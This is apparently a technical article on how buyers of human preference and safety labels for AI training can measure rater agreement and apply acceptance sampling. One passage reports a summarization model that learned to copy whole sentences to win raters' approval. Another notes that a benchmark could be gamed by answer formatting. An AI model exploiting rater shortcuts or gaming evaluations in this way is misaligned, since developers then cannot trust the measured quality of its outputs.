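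The rule gets easier to pass as the number of raters rises. With five raters and no ties, at least three must favour the same answer, and three verdicts on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. Pairs rated at random by five people would therefore always pass, compared with 67% of pairs for four raters and 28% for three. The filter on near-zero averages would remove some of these pairs, but not all. The 10% that the team dropped for wide disagreement must all have had fewer than five usable verdicts.

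A buyer can learn fairly little about how good the raters were from a high kappa after such filtering. Wang and colleagues used the same rule for HelpSteer3-Preference and report a final kappa of 0.890. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. To separate these effects, a buyer needs the kappa from before the filter and the number of raters on each item.

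Filtering also removes disagreements that a developer might want its model to learn from. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after excluding those where every rater saw a tie or a slight difference. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, the figure was about 39%. If the buyer deletes a pair that split raters between a short answer and a thorough one, the reward model can't learn from it that users want different things.

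When the label is a yes or no, the buyer can take a majority vote. MLCommons did this for the answers it used to train AILuminate's automatic judges. It hired two companies, which collected three labels of "violating" or "non-violating" for each answer. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The vote doesn't help when all three raters miss the same problem. MLCommons seems to have worried about this for answers on suicide and self-harm, because it commissioned a Stanford mental health laboratory to label unacceptable answers that an average rater might miss.

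### Automatic consistency rules

Software can easily check every item for contradictions. The Polish *PLLuM* team turned ratings and rankings into pairs and listed the faults that make a pair unusable: identical answers, a missing answer, a duplicate pair, answers to different prompts, or a pair that also appears in the test set. In spot checks, the team also looked for batches in which raters had skipped unusually many items, which could mean that the items were too hard or the workload too heavy.

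Meta's raters chose the better of two answers and labelled each one safe or unsafe. Meta excluded comparisons in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because Touvron and colleagues believed that people would prefer safer answers. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, 47% had two safe answers, and 35% had two unsafe answers.

The rule could test only a small part of the data, because in 82% of the remaining pairs both answers had the same safety label and no choice between them could have broken it. A rater who marked everything safe without reading it would never have had a pair removed. When a pair did break the rule, Meta could not tell what had gone wrong. The rater might have clicked the wrong answer, mislabelled one of the two, or honestly preferred a useful answer with a small safety problem to a blunt refusal.

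Meta doesn't report how many pairs it excluded, though that number would give a rough measure of careless work. For example, if Meta had removed 2 pairs for every 18 it kept in the first group, raters would have contradicted the rule in 10% of the cases where they could. Raters were probably similarly careless with the other 82% of pairs, where the rule could not detect it.

Ji and colleagues showed BeaverTails raters the safety labels from the first stage and required them to rank every safe answer above every harmful one. This prevents contradictions between the labels and the rankings, but a wrong label can then distort the ranking too. Raters could flag labels they thought were wrong, and the researchers re-examined any comparison that involved a flagged label.

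Centific automated some checks that once needed a human reader. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether a prompt matched its assigned subject, task and intent. Other software counted words, identified the language and warned writers whose prompts were too similar. Rajgarhia and colleagues report that these tools, together with one that suggested invented personal data, cut the time per task by more than 40%. They were describing their employer's product, but the saving is plausible because writers could correct mistakes before a reviewer saw them.

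Some faults show up only across a whole batch. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The team suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may have favoured the answer they read last. A buyer can rule out the first explanation by randomising the order of the answers.

### A trial model

The last type of check trains a model on the labels and tests the result. Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches, partly so that raters would always judge the newest version of the model, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. On these held-out comparisons, the final reward models matched the raters' choices 63% of the time for helpfulness and 65% for safety.

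It is hard to judge a vendor by how often a reward model agrees with its labels. Suppose a reward model matches careful raters on 70% of comparisons, and in the next batch the raters reverse one label in ten. The model would match about 66% of the new labels, but chance alone could produce a fall that size between two test sets of 1,000 comparisons. Scores would also tend to fall as Llama 2 improved and its answers became more alike, even if the raters were as careful as before. Meta presents the test sets as a measure of its reward models and does not describe using them to reject a batch.

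Comparisons between whole datasets give larger differences. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on four datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons with agreed answers.

| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant, written and rated by volunteers | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's 2022 preference data | 73.9% |
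| HelpSteer | 66.1% |

HelpSteer came last, although Scale AI had reviewed every annotation at least twice. The labels may not have been the reason, since all of HelpSteer's answers came from a single model and its prompts came from business tasks that have little in common with much of RewardBench. A trial model's score depends on the prompts, answers and labels together, so a low score doesn't show which of them to fix.

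The benchmark used to check labels can also be faulty. In 2025 Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench for their new reward models, partly because the best models already scored above 95%. They also pointed out that right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions were formatted differently, so a model could score well by recognising the format. A buyer relying on that part of the benchmark could have accepted labels that taught a model nothing about mathematics.

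Trial models are also slow, because the buyer learns nothing until it has collected enough labels to train one. A misunderstanding on the first day can therefore affect the whole batch. The buyer then has to choose a minimum acceptable score. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes the link between the quality of preference labels and a model's later performance as unclear, which leaves little basis for writing such a minimum into a contract.

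### What developers disclose

Large developers have historically disclosed little about the people who label their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they publish, reports that in 2023 every company it assessed was opaque about data labour. Companies disclosed some new information for the 2024 edition, but much of what they added on this subject was that they did not use human labour to create training data. Even if companies that buy labels disclosed who did the work, readers would still not know how those companies inspect it. For example, the list of outsourced work in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows what the company buys, but not how often it rejects a delivery.

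Published descriptions can also be too vague to interpret. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of language technology research from 2018 to 2025, recorded whether each paper reported any quality control or filtering after collection. In a test of 71 cases, two human coders agreed on this 66% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.19, compared with 83% and a kappa of 0.63 on whether a paper described how its annotators were trained. Some of the disagreement may have come from the coders rather than the papers, because a language model and a human agreed on filtering 86% of the time in a separate comparison of 64 cases.

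## What inspecting a sample of a batch can prove

Most buyers can afford to inspect only part of what they buy. BeaverTails, for instance, checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if its researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. A rule like this gives much more protection on large batches than on small ones. In a batch of 200 labels, the buyer would inspect 20 and allow two disagreements, so a batch with 20% defects would pass 19% of the time. In a batch of 2,000 with the same defect rate, the buyer would inspect 200 and allow 20 disagreements, and the batch would pass less than once in 1,000 times. The number of labels inspected matters much more than the percentage, and acceptance sampling is a method for choosing that number.

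### From telephone parts to labels

Acceptance sampling began in factories. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to judge separate lots of a product with as little inspection as possible. The Bell System, the American telephone company, adopted its plans, and the US military applied the method to bullets during the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that without any testing, bad ammunition could have reached the battlefield, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Checking a label doesn't destroy it, but a developer's expert may need as long to judge an answer as the rater did, so checking every label could double the work.

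Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) applied the method to labelled data in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, and believe they were the first to do so. They trace the method to a 1943 paper by Dodge, but that paper dealt with continuous production lines. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes Dodge's procedure. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to checking every unit after finding a defect.

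A reviewer could check all of a new rater's labels until 50 in a row are right, then check one in ten. This would suit a buyer who receives labels daily rather than in batches. A rater who gets one label in ten wrong would produce about 1,900 labels, on average, before reaching a clean run of 50, so the reviewer would catch most of that rater's early mistakes but would have a lot to read.

### Two error rates and two risks

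To judge a whole batch from one sample, the buyer first chooses four numbers:

- The acceptable error rate, p_a, is a rate at which the buyer wants to accept the batch.
- The unacceptable error rate, p_r, is a higher rate at which the buyer wants to reject it.
- The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is p_a. The vendor bears this risk.
- The consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is p_r. The buyer bears this one.

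According to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, both risks typically range from 1% to 20%. The buyer then looks for a sample size, n, and a critical number, c, which is the largest number of errors the sample can contain if the batch is to pass. If X is the number of errors in the sample, the plan must satisfy two inequalities:

P(X ≤ c when the error rate is p_a) ≥ 1 − α

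P(X ≤ c when the error rate is p_r) ≤ β

The first protects the vendor and the second the buyer. Neither covers batches with an error rate between p_a and p_r, a range that Klie and colleagues call the indifference zone.

The vendor benefits from a high p_a, so the two sides need to agree on it before work starts. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* explains that the US military's sampling standard assumes the buyer and supplier have already agreed on this rate. Under the standard, the buyer also switches to a stricter plan when a supplier's recent lots are worse than the agreed rate.

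### A plan for 1,000 labels

Suppose a buyer checking a batch of 1,000 labels considers an error rate of 1% (10 errors) acceptable and 3% (30 errors) unacceptable. The buyer tolerates a 1% chance of rejecting a batch with 10 errors (the producer's risk) and a 10% chance of accepting one with 30 (the consumer's risk).

If a batch of N labels has D errors, the chance that a random sample of n labels includes exactly k of them is

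P(X = k) = C(D, k) · C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The buyer starts with a critical number of 0 and finds the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk to 10%. If this plan would reject too many good batches, the buyer raises the critical number by one and tries again.

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, worked through an example with the same batch size, unacceptable rate and consumer's risk, and rounded sample sizes to the nearest five. The first four rows below use their sample sizes. The last row and all the rejection rates come from the formula.

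| Errors allowed | Labels inspected | Chance of rejecting a batch with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 54% |
| 2 | 170 | 23% |
| 4 | 250 | 8% |
| 6 | 325 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 360 | 0.6% |

The smallest plan that meets both conditions is therefore to inspect 360 labels and accept the batch if no more than 7 are wrong. If 3% of the labels in a batch are wrong, this plan accepts the batch 9.9% of the time. Klie and colleagues give a plan for the same settings that inspects 428 labels and allows up to 8 errors. Their plan also meets both conditions but requires 68 more inspections.

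A buyer who trusts the vendor might choose a smaller sample. Dodge and Romig assumed that a supplier's usual defect rate was 0.45% and that someone would inspect every item in a rejected lot. On those assumptions, allowing two errors in a sample of 170 items required the fewest inspections, an average of 205 per lot.

The 360-label plan separates very good batches from bad ones, but accepts those in between about half the time. It would accept a batch with 2% errors 56% of the time, and one with 5% errors less than 0.1% of the time.

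β is the chance that a bad batch passes inspection. Klie and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below p_a. The share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on what the vendor sends. If half of a vendor's batches have 1% errors and half have 3%, about 9% of the accepted batches will be bad. If nine in ten have 3% errors, 47% of the accepted batches will be bad under the same inspection plan. This is a good reason to follow the military standard and tighten inspection after poor deliveries.

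The buyer also has to decide what happens to rejected batches. Staff can inspect every label in them and correct the errors, along with any errors found in the samples. If all of a vendor's batches have 2% errors, this lowers the average to 0.7%, but staff have to inspect an average of 639 labels in every 1,000, so most of the saving from sampling is lost.

### Inspecting in stages

A double plan often lets the buyer stop early. For the same rates and risks, the buyer could inspect 210 labels, accept the batch if at most two are wrong, and reject it if more than eight are. With three to eight errors, the buyer would inspect another 210 labels and accept the batch if the two samples together had eight or fewer. A batch with 1% errors would need about 284 inspections on average, compared with 360 for the single plan. A batch with 3% errors would need about 380, because the first sample would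 usually contain three to eight errors and require a second.

In a sequential plan, the buyer decides after checking each label whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. The usual method keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the unacceptable error rate than the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate is 1% and the unacceptable rate is 3%, each error adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, and each correct label subtracts about 0.02. The buyer rejects the batch if the score reaches 4.50 and accepts it if the score falls to −2.29. A batch with no errors in the sample would pass after 113 labels, and each error would delay acceptance by about 55 more. Five errors in the first 53 labels would lead to rejection. These figures are for a very large batch, so they are slightly cautious for a batch of 1,000.

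Sequential inspection can go on for a long time when the true error rate lies between the two chosen rates. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the sample reaches the size set by the single plan, and using that plan's critical number to decide whether to accept the batch.

### How much inspection this saves

Many dataset creators try to estimate the error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* reports that 18% of the papers with human annotation gave an error rate. Among those that inspected only a subset, the median size was 200 labels, and the survey found no paper that gave a statistical reason for its sample size. With 200 labels and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the buyer can't tell a good batch from a mediocre one. The survey recommends inspecting at least 500.

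Klie and colleagues calculated that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate. They then simulated acceptance sampling 1,000 times on each of two datasets that other researchers had already searched for errors. CoNLL 2003, which marks names of people, places and organisations, had errors in 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%). IMDB, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, had 499 errors among 24,799 items (2.01%). The simulations used a strict setting, with the same rates and risks as the worked plan above, and a relaxed setting, with rates of 2% and 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%.

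| | Single plan | Sequential plan with a stopping limit (average) | Estimating the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 |

The last column gives the sample needed for a margin of 1 point in the strict setting and 2 points in the relaxed one, assuming the true rate is p_a. The plans rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time, as they should, since its error rate is above both unacceptable rates. IMDB's error rate fell in the indifference zone under the strict setting, and the results were inconclusive. Under the relaxed setting, most plans usually accepted it.

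The savings were largest for CoNLL 2003, where errors turned up so often that a sequential plan could stop early. For IMDB in the relaxed setting, though, the single plan needed more inspections than estimation did. A plan's yes or no may be enough for a buyer deciding whether to pay for a batch, but one deciding whether to retrain raters or drop the vendor will want an estimate that shows if the error rate is 4% or 14%. Klie and colleagues relied on calculations and simulations, and say the plans would be worth trying in real annotation projects.

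### Rare defects

Sampling gives much weaker assurance when a few bad labels could do serious harm. Meta closely examined 180 demonstrations for Llama 2 but did not report a defect count. If a buyer drew 180 items at random and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.65% at 95% confidence, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^180 = 0.05. In a collection the size of Meta's 27,540 demonstrations, that would be about 455 bad items.

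To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, the buyer needs to inspect ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) items:

| Share of items with the defect | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The last figure is larger than Meta's whole collection because the formula treats the supply of items as unlimited. In a collection of 27,540, a rate of 0.01% means about three bad items, and the buyer would have to inspect about 17,400 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,995 would contain only about three of the collection's roughly 28 bad items.

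Developers can instead search for rare defects, for example by using keywords or a classifier to pick out suspicious labels. This can find far more errors per hour than random inspection, but it doesn't show how many errors the search missed. Similarly, *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that checking the items a search system returns certifies nothing about any relevant items it left out. Even an auditor who uses earlier results to choose each item must label about as many excluded items as the paper's audit designs require.

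A batch can also have a low overall error rate when many of its most important labels are wrong. If raters mark 5% of a batch as unsafe, a sample of 360 will include about 18 of those labels. The batch would still pass the plan above if seven of the 18 were wrong and the rest of the sample was right. The buyer could avoid this by treating the unsafe labels as a separate batch. A delivery of 1,000 would contain only 50 of them, few enough to inspect them all.

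Pooling many kinds of harm creates the same problem. A Chinese technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, defines a "sampling qualified rate" for training data as the percentage of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks. A high rate would show that these risks are uncommon taken together, but the sample might miss the rarest and most dangerous ones.

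### Inspectors who make mistakes

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. That may be reasonable for a lamp that either lights or doesn't, but it is a poor assumption about people who judge chatbot answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of items that a fallible judge will flag:

apparent rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

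Here p is the true error rate, s is the share of real errors that the inspector catches, and f is the share of correct labels that the inspector wrongly flags. Suppose an inspector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct labels. A batch with 2% errors will appear to have an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%, and most of the flagged labels will be correct. Under the 360-label plan, this inspector would reject even a perfect batch more than 99% of the time.

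Errors that the inspector misses favour the vendor, because they make a bad batch more likely to be accepted. If the inspector catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, the chance of accepting a batch with 3% errors rises from 10% to about 33%.

A buyer who knows s and f can solve the formula for p and recover the true rate of 2%, but a small error in f changes the result substantially. If the real false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, an apparent rate of 6.5% implies a true rate of 3.3%, and if it is 6%, the true rate is 0.7%. To measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within 1 point, the buyer would need to test the inspector on about 1,800 labels known to be correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, as it is for an inspector who flags good and bad items at similar rates.

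*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes moving the pass threshold to allow for the judge's errors. With this inspector, true rates of 1% and 3% appear as 5.75% and 7.25%, which are much harder to tell apart. Even if the inspector judged all 1,000 labels once, no cutoff would keep both risks within the buyer's limits. A cutoff that wrongly rejected 1% of good batches would accept more than half of the bad ones.

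A remedy that takes less work is to have a second person review only the flagged labels, which would number about 23 in a sample of 360 from the batch with 2% errors. A careful reviewer could remove most of the false alarms but could not catch errors that the first inspector missed.

Developers can also use language models as inspectors, which makes it affordable to check every label, but the models can miss many errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model judging conversations with AI agents that handled transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate. Likewise, if an inspector catches only 20% of label errors and finds none in 180 items, the true error rate could still be 8.3%, five times the upper limit for a perfect inspector.

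Inspectors can also be consistent and thorough while applying the wrong standard. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from the dataset, which labels relationships between people and organisations in text, and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later relabelled the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%, according to the annotation survey. (*Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED* (2023) gives the share of changed labels as 22.1%.) The size of the sample can't explain the gap, because a random sample of 300 with 6.7% errors implies a true rate between about 4% and 10%. The survey nevertheless uses the case to argue for larger samples.

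The two groups probably disagreed about what counted as an error. *Re-TACRED* (2021), the paper on the relabelling, notes that the creators had judged the 300 items against "what they considered to be the correct labels". The relabelling project revised the guidelines before relabelling. Inspecting 3,000 items by the original standard would probably have given the creators a more precise version of the same low estimate.

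### Errors that come in clusters

Careless labels often come from a few people. Suppose 20 raters each label 50 items, and one of them chooses at random between two options while the others make no mistakes. About 25 of that rater's labels will be wrong, which is 2.5% of the batch. A buyer using the 360-label plan would accept this batch about 27% of the time. A buyer who rejected it but counted only total errors would not learn that one rater had made them all.

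Klie and colleagues' method assumes that errors are independent, but the formula holds for a simple random sample of individual labels however the errors arose, because every label has the same chance of selection. The formula fails when the buyer picks labels in groups. For example, inspecting every label from seven randomly chosen raters would cover 350 labels, nearly as many as the plan requires, but would miss the careless rater 65% of the time.

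Taking a few labels from every rater works better. With three from each, 60 in all, the buyer has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the careless rater's errors, compared with 79% for 60 labels drawn from the whole batch. With ten from each, the buyer has a 96% chance of finding at least three errors among the careless rater's ten. A rater who errs on 2% of labels would do that badly less than once in 1,000 times. The buyer can therefore identify the careless rater after 200 inspections, have someone else redo that rater's 50 labels, and keep the other 950.

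Dodge and Romig similarly advised factories to include in a lot only items made under essentially the same conditions, and not to group batches that were likely to differ in quality. A developer should therefore judge deliveries from different vendors separately, and do the same with data collected before and after a change in its guidelines. Otherwise a small, poor delivery can pass inspection because it is combined with a large, clean one.

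### Defects that suit sampling

Sampling works well for fairly common defects that trained inspectors can recognise by applying the guidelines. Examples include factual errors, answers in the wrong language, and safety labels that contradict an explicit rule. By inspecting a few hundred items, a developer can tell whether such defects affect 1% or 5% of a batch.

Sampling inspection is harder to apply to preferences because the inspector often has no correct answer to compare them with. Factory inspectors also made judgement calls, such as the assessments of finish or colour that Dodge and Romig allowed, but they could hold the item next to a standard sample. A buyer inspecting a preference can usually only ask another person to choose.

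Suppose two careful people disagree on 25% of comparisons. Even the best raters would almost certainly fail a plan that counts every disagreement as an error and allows 7 errors in 360 comparisons. The buyer could instead treat 25% as the acceptable rate of disagreement and look for an increase. If raters began answering one comparison in ten at random, disagreement would rise only to 27.5%. Detecting that change with the same 1% and 10% risks would take about 4,000 inspections, because most careless answers would be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

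Inspecting a larger sample would make the buyer more confident in the batch without revealing a bias that inspectors and raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

Buyers can still use a sample to check the parts of preference work that have a right answer, such as whether a rater chose an answer with a factual error that disqualifies it under the guidelines, or whether a rater's written reason describes the answers the rater saw. For close choices between two good answers, a buyer can measure how often raters agree with its own staff, but it can't interpret the result without knowing how often its staff agree with one another.

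## Measured agreement between researchers and raters

To judge raters by how often they agree with its own staff, a developer also needs to know how often its staff agree with one another. OpenAI published both figures for two early projects. In the second, trained raters chose the same summary as a researcher about three-quarters of the time, and researchers agreed with one another about as often.

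### OpenAI's early studies

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, bought labels from Scale AI. Raters picked the most positive of four continuations of a fiction passage in one task, and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. Scale AI tested its freelancers with gold items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed people who did badly. Afterwards, two of the paper's authors labelled a sample of 100 questions that five raters had already answered.

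The authors agreed with each other on about 62% of the fiction questions and 61% of the summaries. They agreed with the raters on only 44% and 38%. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46%, which the appendix lists as agreement between two raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats them.)

Raters who shared the researchers' standard but made more random mistakes would agree with the researchers more often than with one another. On the fiction task, the raters agreed with the researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38%. On the summaries, they agreed with the researchers 38% of the time and with one another 46%, which could mean that the raters shared a standard the researchers did not. Each comparison with the researchers has a margin of error of 5 points, so neither gap is conclusive.

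The trained model gave stronger evidence. After learning from 60,000 labels, it mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate, and acknowledged that they had failed to detect this. Gold items would probably not have revealed it either if the trusted raters who supplied the answers had the same habit.

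*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes much closer supervision of raters. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions. During paid training, raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After training, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could compare raters. The researchers also did the task occasionally, discussed disagreements with raters in video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

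These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Each comparison had only two summaries, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. The margins of error overlap, so the result doesn't show that the raters were more reliable than the researchers. Both figures come from summaries written by one small model and exclude comparisons where either person had no preference. Across all the training data, the team estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

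Kappa allows a rough comparison between the two projects. Researchers agreed with each other on summaries almost equally in both, at 0.48 in the first and 0.46 in the second. Agreement between researchers and raters, however, rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or to 0.46 across the training data. Close supervision is a likely reason for the rise, although OpenAI also changed the raters, the models and the number of options.

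### InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 papers

Ouyang and colleagues report that, for InstructGPT, raters who had passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (margin of error 1.5 points), while untested raters agreed 77.3% of the time (1.3 points). Given these margins, the gap is probably not due to chance.

The result shows that agreement of about 73% is no evidence that the screening worked, but it doesn't show that screening made the raters worse. The untested group produced no training data, so the two groups may have compared different answers, and easier comparisons would raise agreement. Raters who follow a simple rule also agree more than raters who weigh several considerations.

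The InstructGPT paper compares these figures with the 73% agreement between researchers in the summarization study, which involved a different task. Its account of data collection does not report how often the hired raters agreed with InstructGPT's researchers, although candidates had to agree with those researchers to be hired.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had not selected raters by agreement, and found afterwards that Anthropic's researchers and raters made the same choice about 63% of the time, which they call poor. The estimate is based on about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 5 points either way. They suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. However, they had already excluded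 comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it was trained on the raters' choices. This is possible because training on thousands of choices can average out individual raters' careless mistakes.

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) measured agreement on safety data, but only among hired workers. Workers tried to make a model say something bad and scored their own success from 0 to 4. Three other people scored 1,000 of these attempts. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 among all four people and 0.49 when the scores were reduced to success or failure. Excluding the attacker's score raised the second figure to 0.55. Attackers may have judged the result by what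 they had hoped to get, which the other three could only infer.

The table gives the percentages from these studies, with margins of error where the papers state them.

| Study and task | Researchers and raters | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, fiction, four options | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 2% | 62 ± 5% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries, four options | 38 ± 5% | 46 ± 2% | 61 ± 5% |
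| Stiennon and colleagues, one model's summaries | 77 ± 2% | | 73 ± 4% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 73 ± 3% | 72% | |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened raters | | 72.6 ± 1.5% | |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened raters | | 77.3 ± 1.3% | |
| Bai and colleagues, chatbot answers | About 63% | | |

### What 73% agreement says about accuracy

A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Two judges choose between two answers, one of which is better, and each picks the better one with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

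agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers agree 73% of the time, the chance that each is right, p, is about 84%. A rater who was always right would match a single researcher only 84% of the time, so a buyer that required 90% agreement would probably reject a perfect rater. If Anthropic's researchers were also right 84% of the time, their 63% agreement with its raters implies that the raters were right about 69% of the time.

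The model can be tested against one of the summarization results. Raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training data, which under the model implies that each was right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would match an equally accurate researcher about 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%. Voting would not have raised agreement at all if the disagreements had all come from comparisons on which everyone chose at random.

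The model is based on the assumptions that every comparison has a right answer, all comparisons are equally hard, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Real comparisons differ in difficulty. If 46% were obvious and the rest were coin flips, two judges would still agree 73% of the time, but each would be right only 73% of the time.

Shared mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose that on 10% of comparisons something misleads both judges into the same wrong choice. They then need to agree on only 70% of the rest to reach 73% agreement overall, which implies that each judge is right on about 73% of all comparisons. OpenAI's raters could ask researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This probably helped them apply the instructions, but it could also have spread any mistakes the researchers made.

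A developer can improve its answer key by having staff discuss the items. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) argues that researchers' separate judgments need some improvement before they can serve as a good baseline, and suggests having more researchers rate the same summaries. Discussion is useful when one person points out an error the other missed, but less so when a junior researcher defers to a senior one, so staff should record their own choices before the discussion.

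### Close calls

Agreement also depends on how far apart the two answers score. In the reward-model formula, a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer 98% of the time when the gap is 4 points, so two independent raters would agree on 96% of such pairs. When the gap is half a point, those figures fall to 62% and 53%.

Llama 2's raters also agreed more often on clearly different answers than on similar ones. Touvron and colleagues report how often their reward models predicted the rater's choice at each strength of preference, but not these agreement rates.

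| Rater's verdict on the chosen answer | Safety model on safety data | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

These percentages measure agreement between a model and a rater, so they also reflect the model's mistakes. Raters can have called one answer significantly better in at most 24% of the safety comparisons, because a larger share would have pushed the overall average above 64.5%.

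Ratings of the finished models fit the same pattern. Touvron and colleagues had three people judge each comparison between Llama 2 and a competitor, and measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models were closely matched.

A difference in agreement between vendors or between months may reflect the mix of clear and close pairs rather than the quality of the raters. If raters agree with researchers on 90% of clear pairs and 55% of close ones, agreement will be 72.5% on a batch with equal numbers of each. The same raters will reach 83% on a batch with 80% clear pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the assistant, which is a good reason to set a separate agreement target for clear pairs.

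### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, about the same range as the InstructGPT contractors. How good this is depends on the share of answers they approved of. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if they approved of half the answers, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

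Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data. Two people judged each pair and could choose either answer or neither. They gave the same verdict 59% of the time, or 81% if "neither" counts as compatible with any choice.

The same people also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, at a different time. The answer a person scored higher matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time. People therefore agreed with themselves across the two formats about as often as they agreed with someone else. The sets of pairs that caused the most disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter. A buyer that discards "ambiguous" items may be discarding many that raters disagree on only because of the question format. However, the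 instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so raters with detailed guidelines might be more consistent.

Language models often agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports agreement of nearly 80% among people and over 90% among models on 300 sampled prompts. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found higher agreement among models, and warned that this agreement may reflect bias and a lack of diversity.

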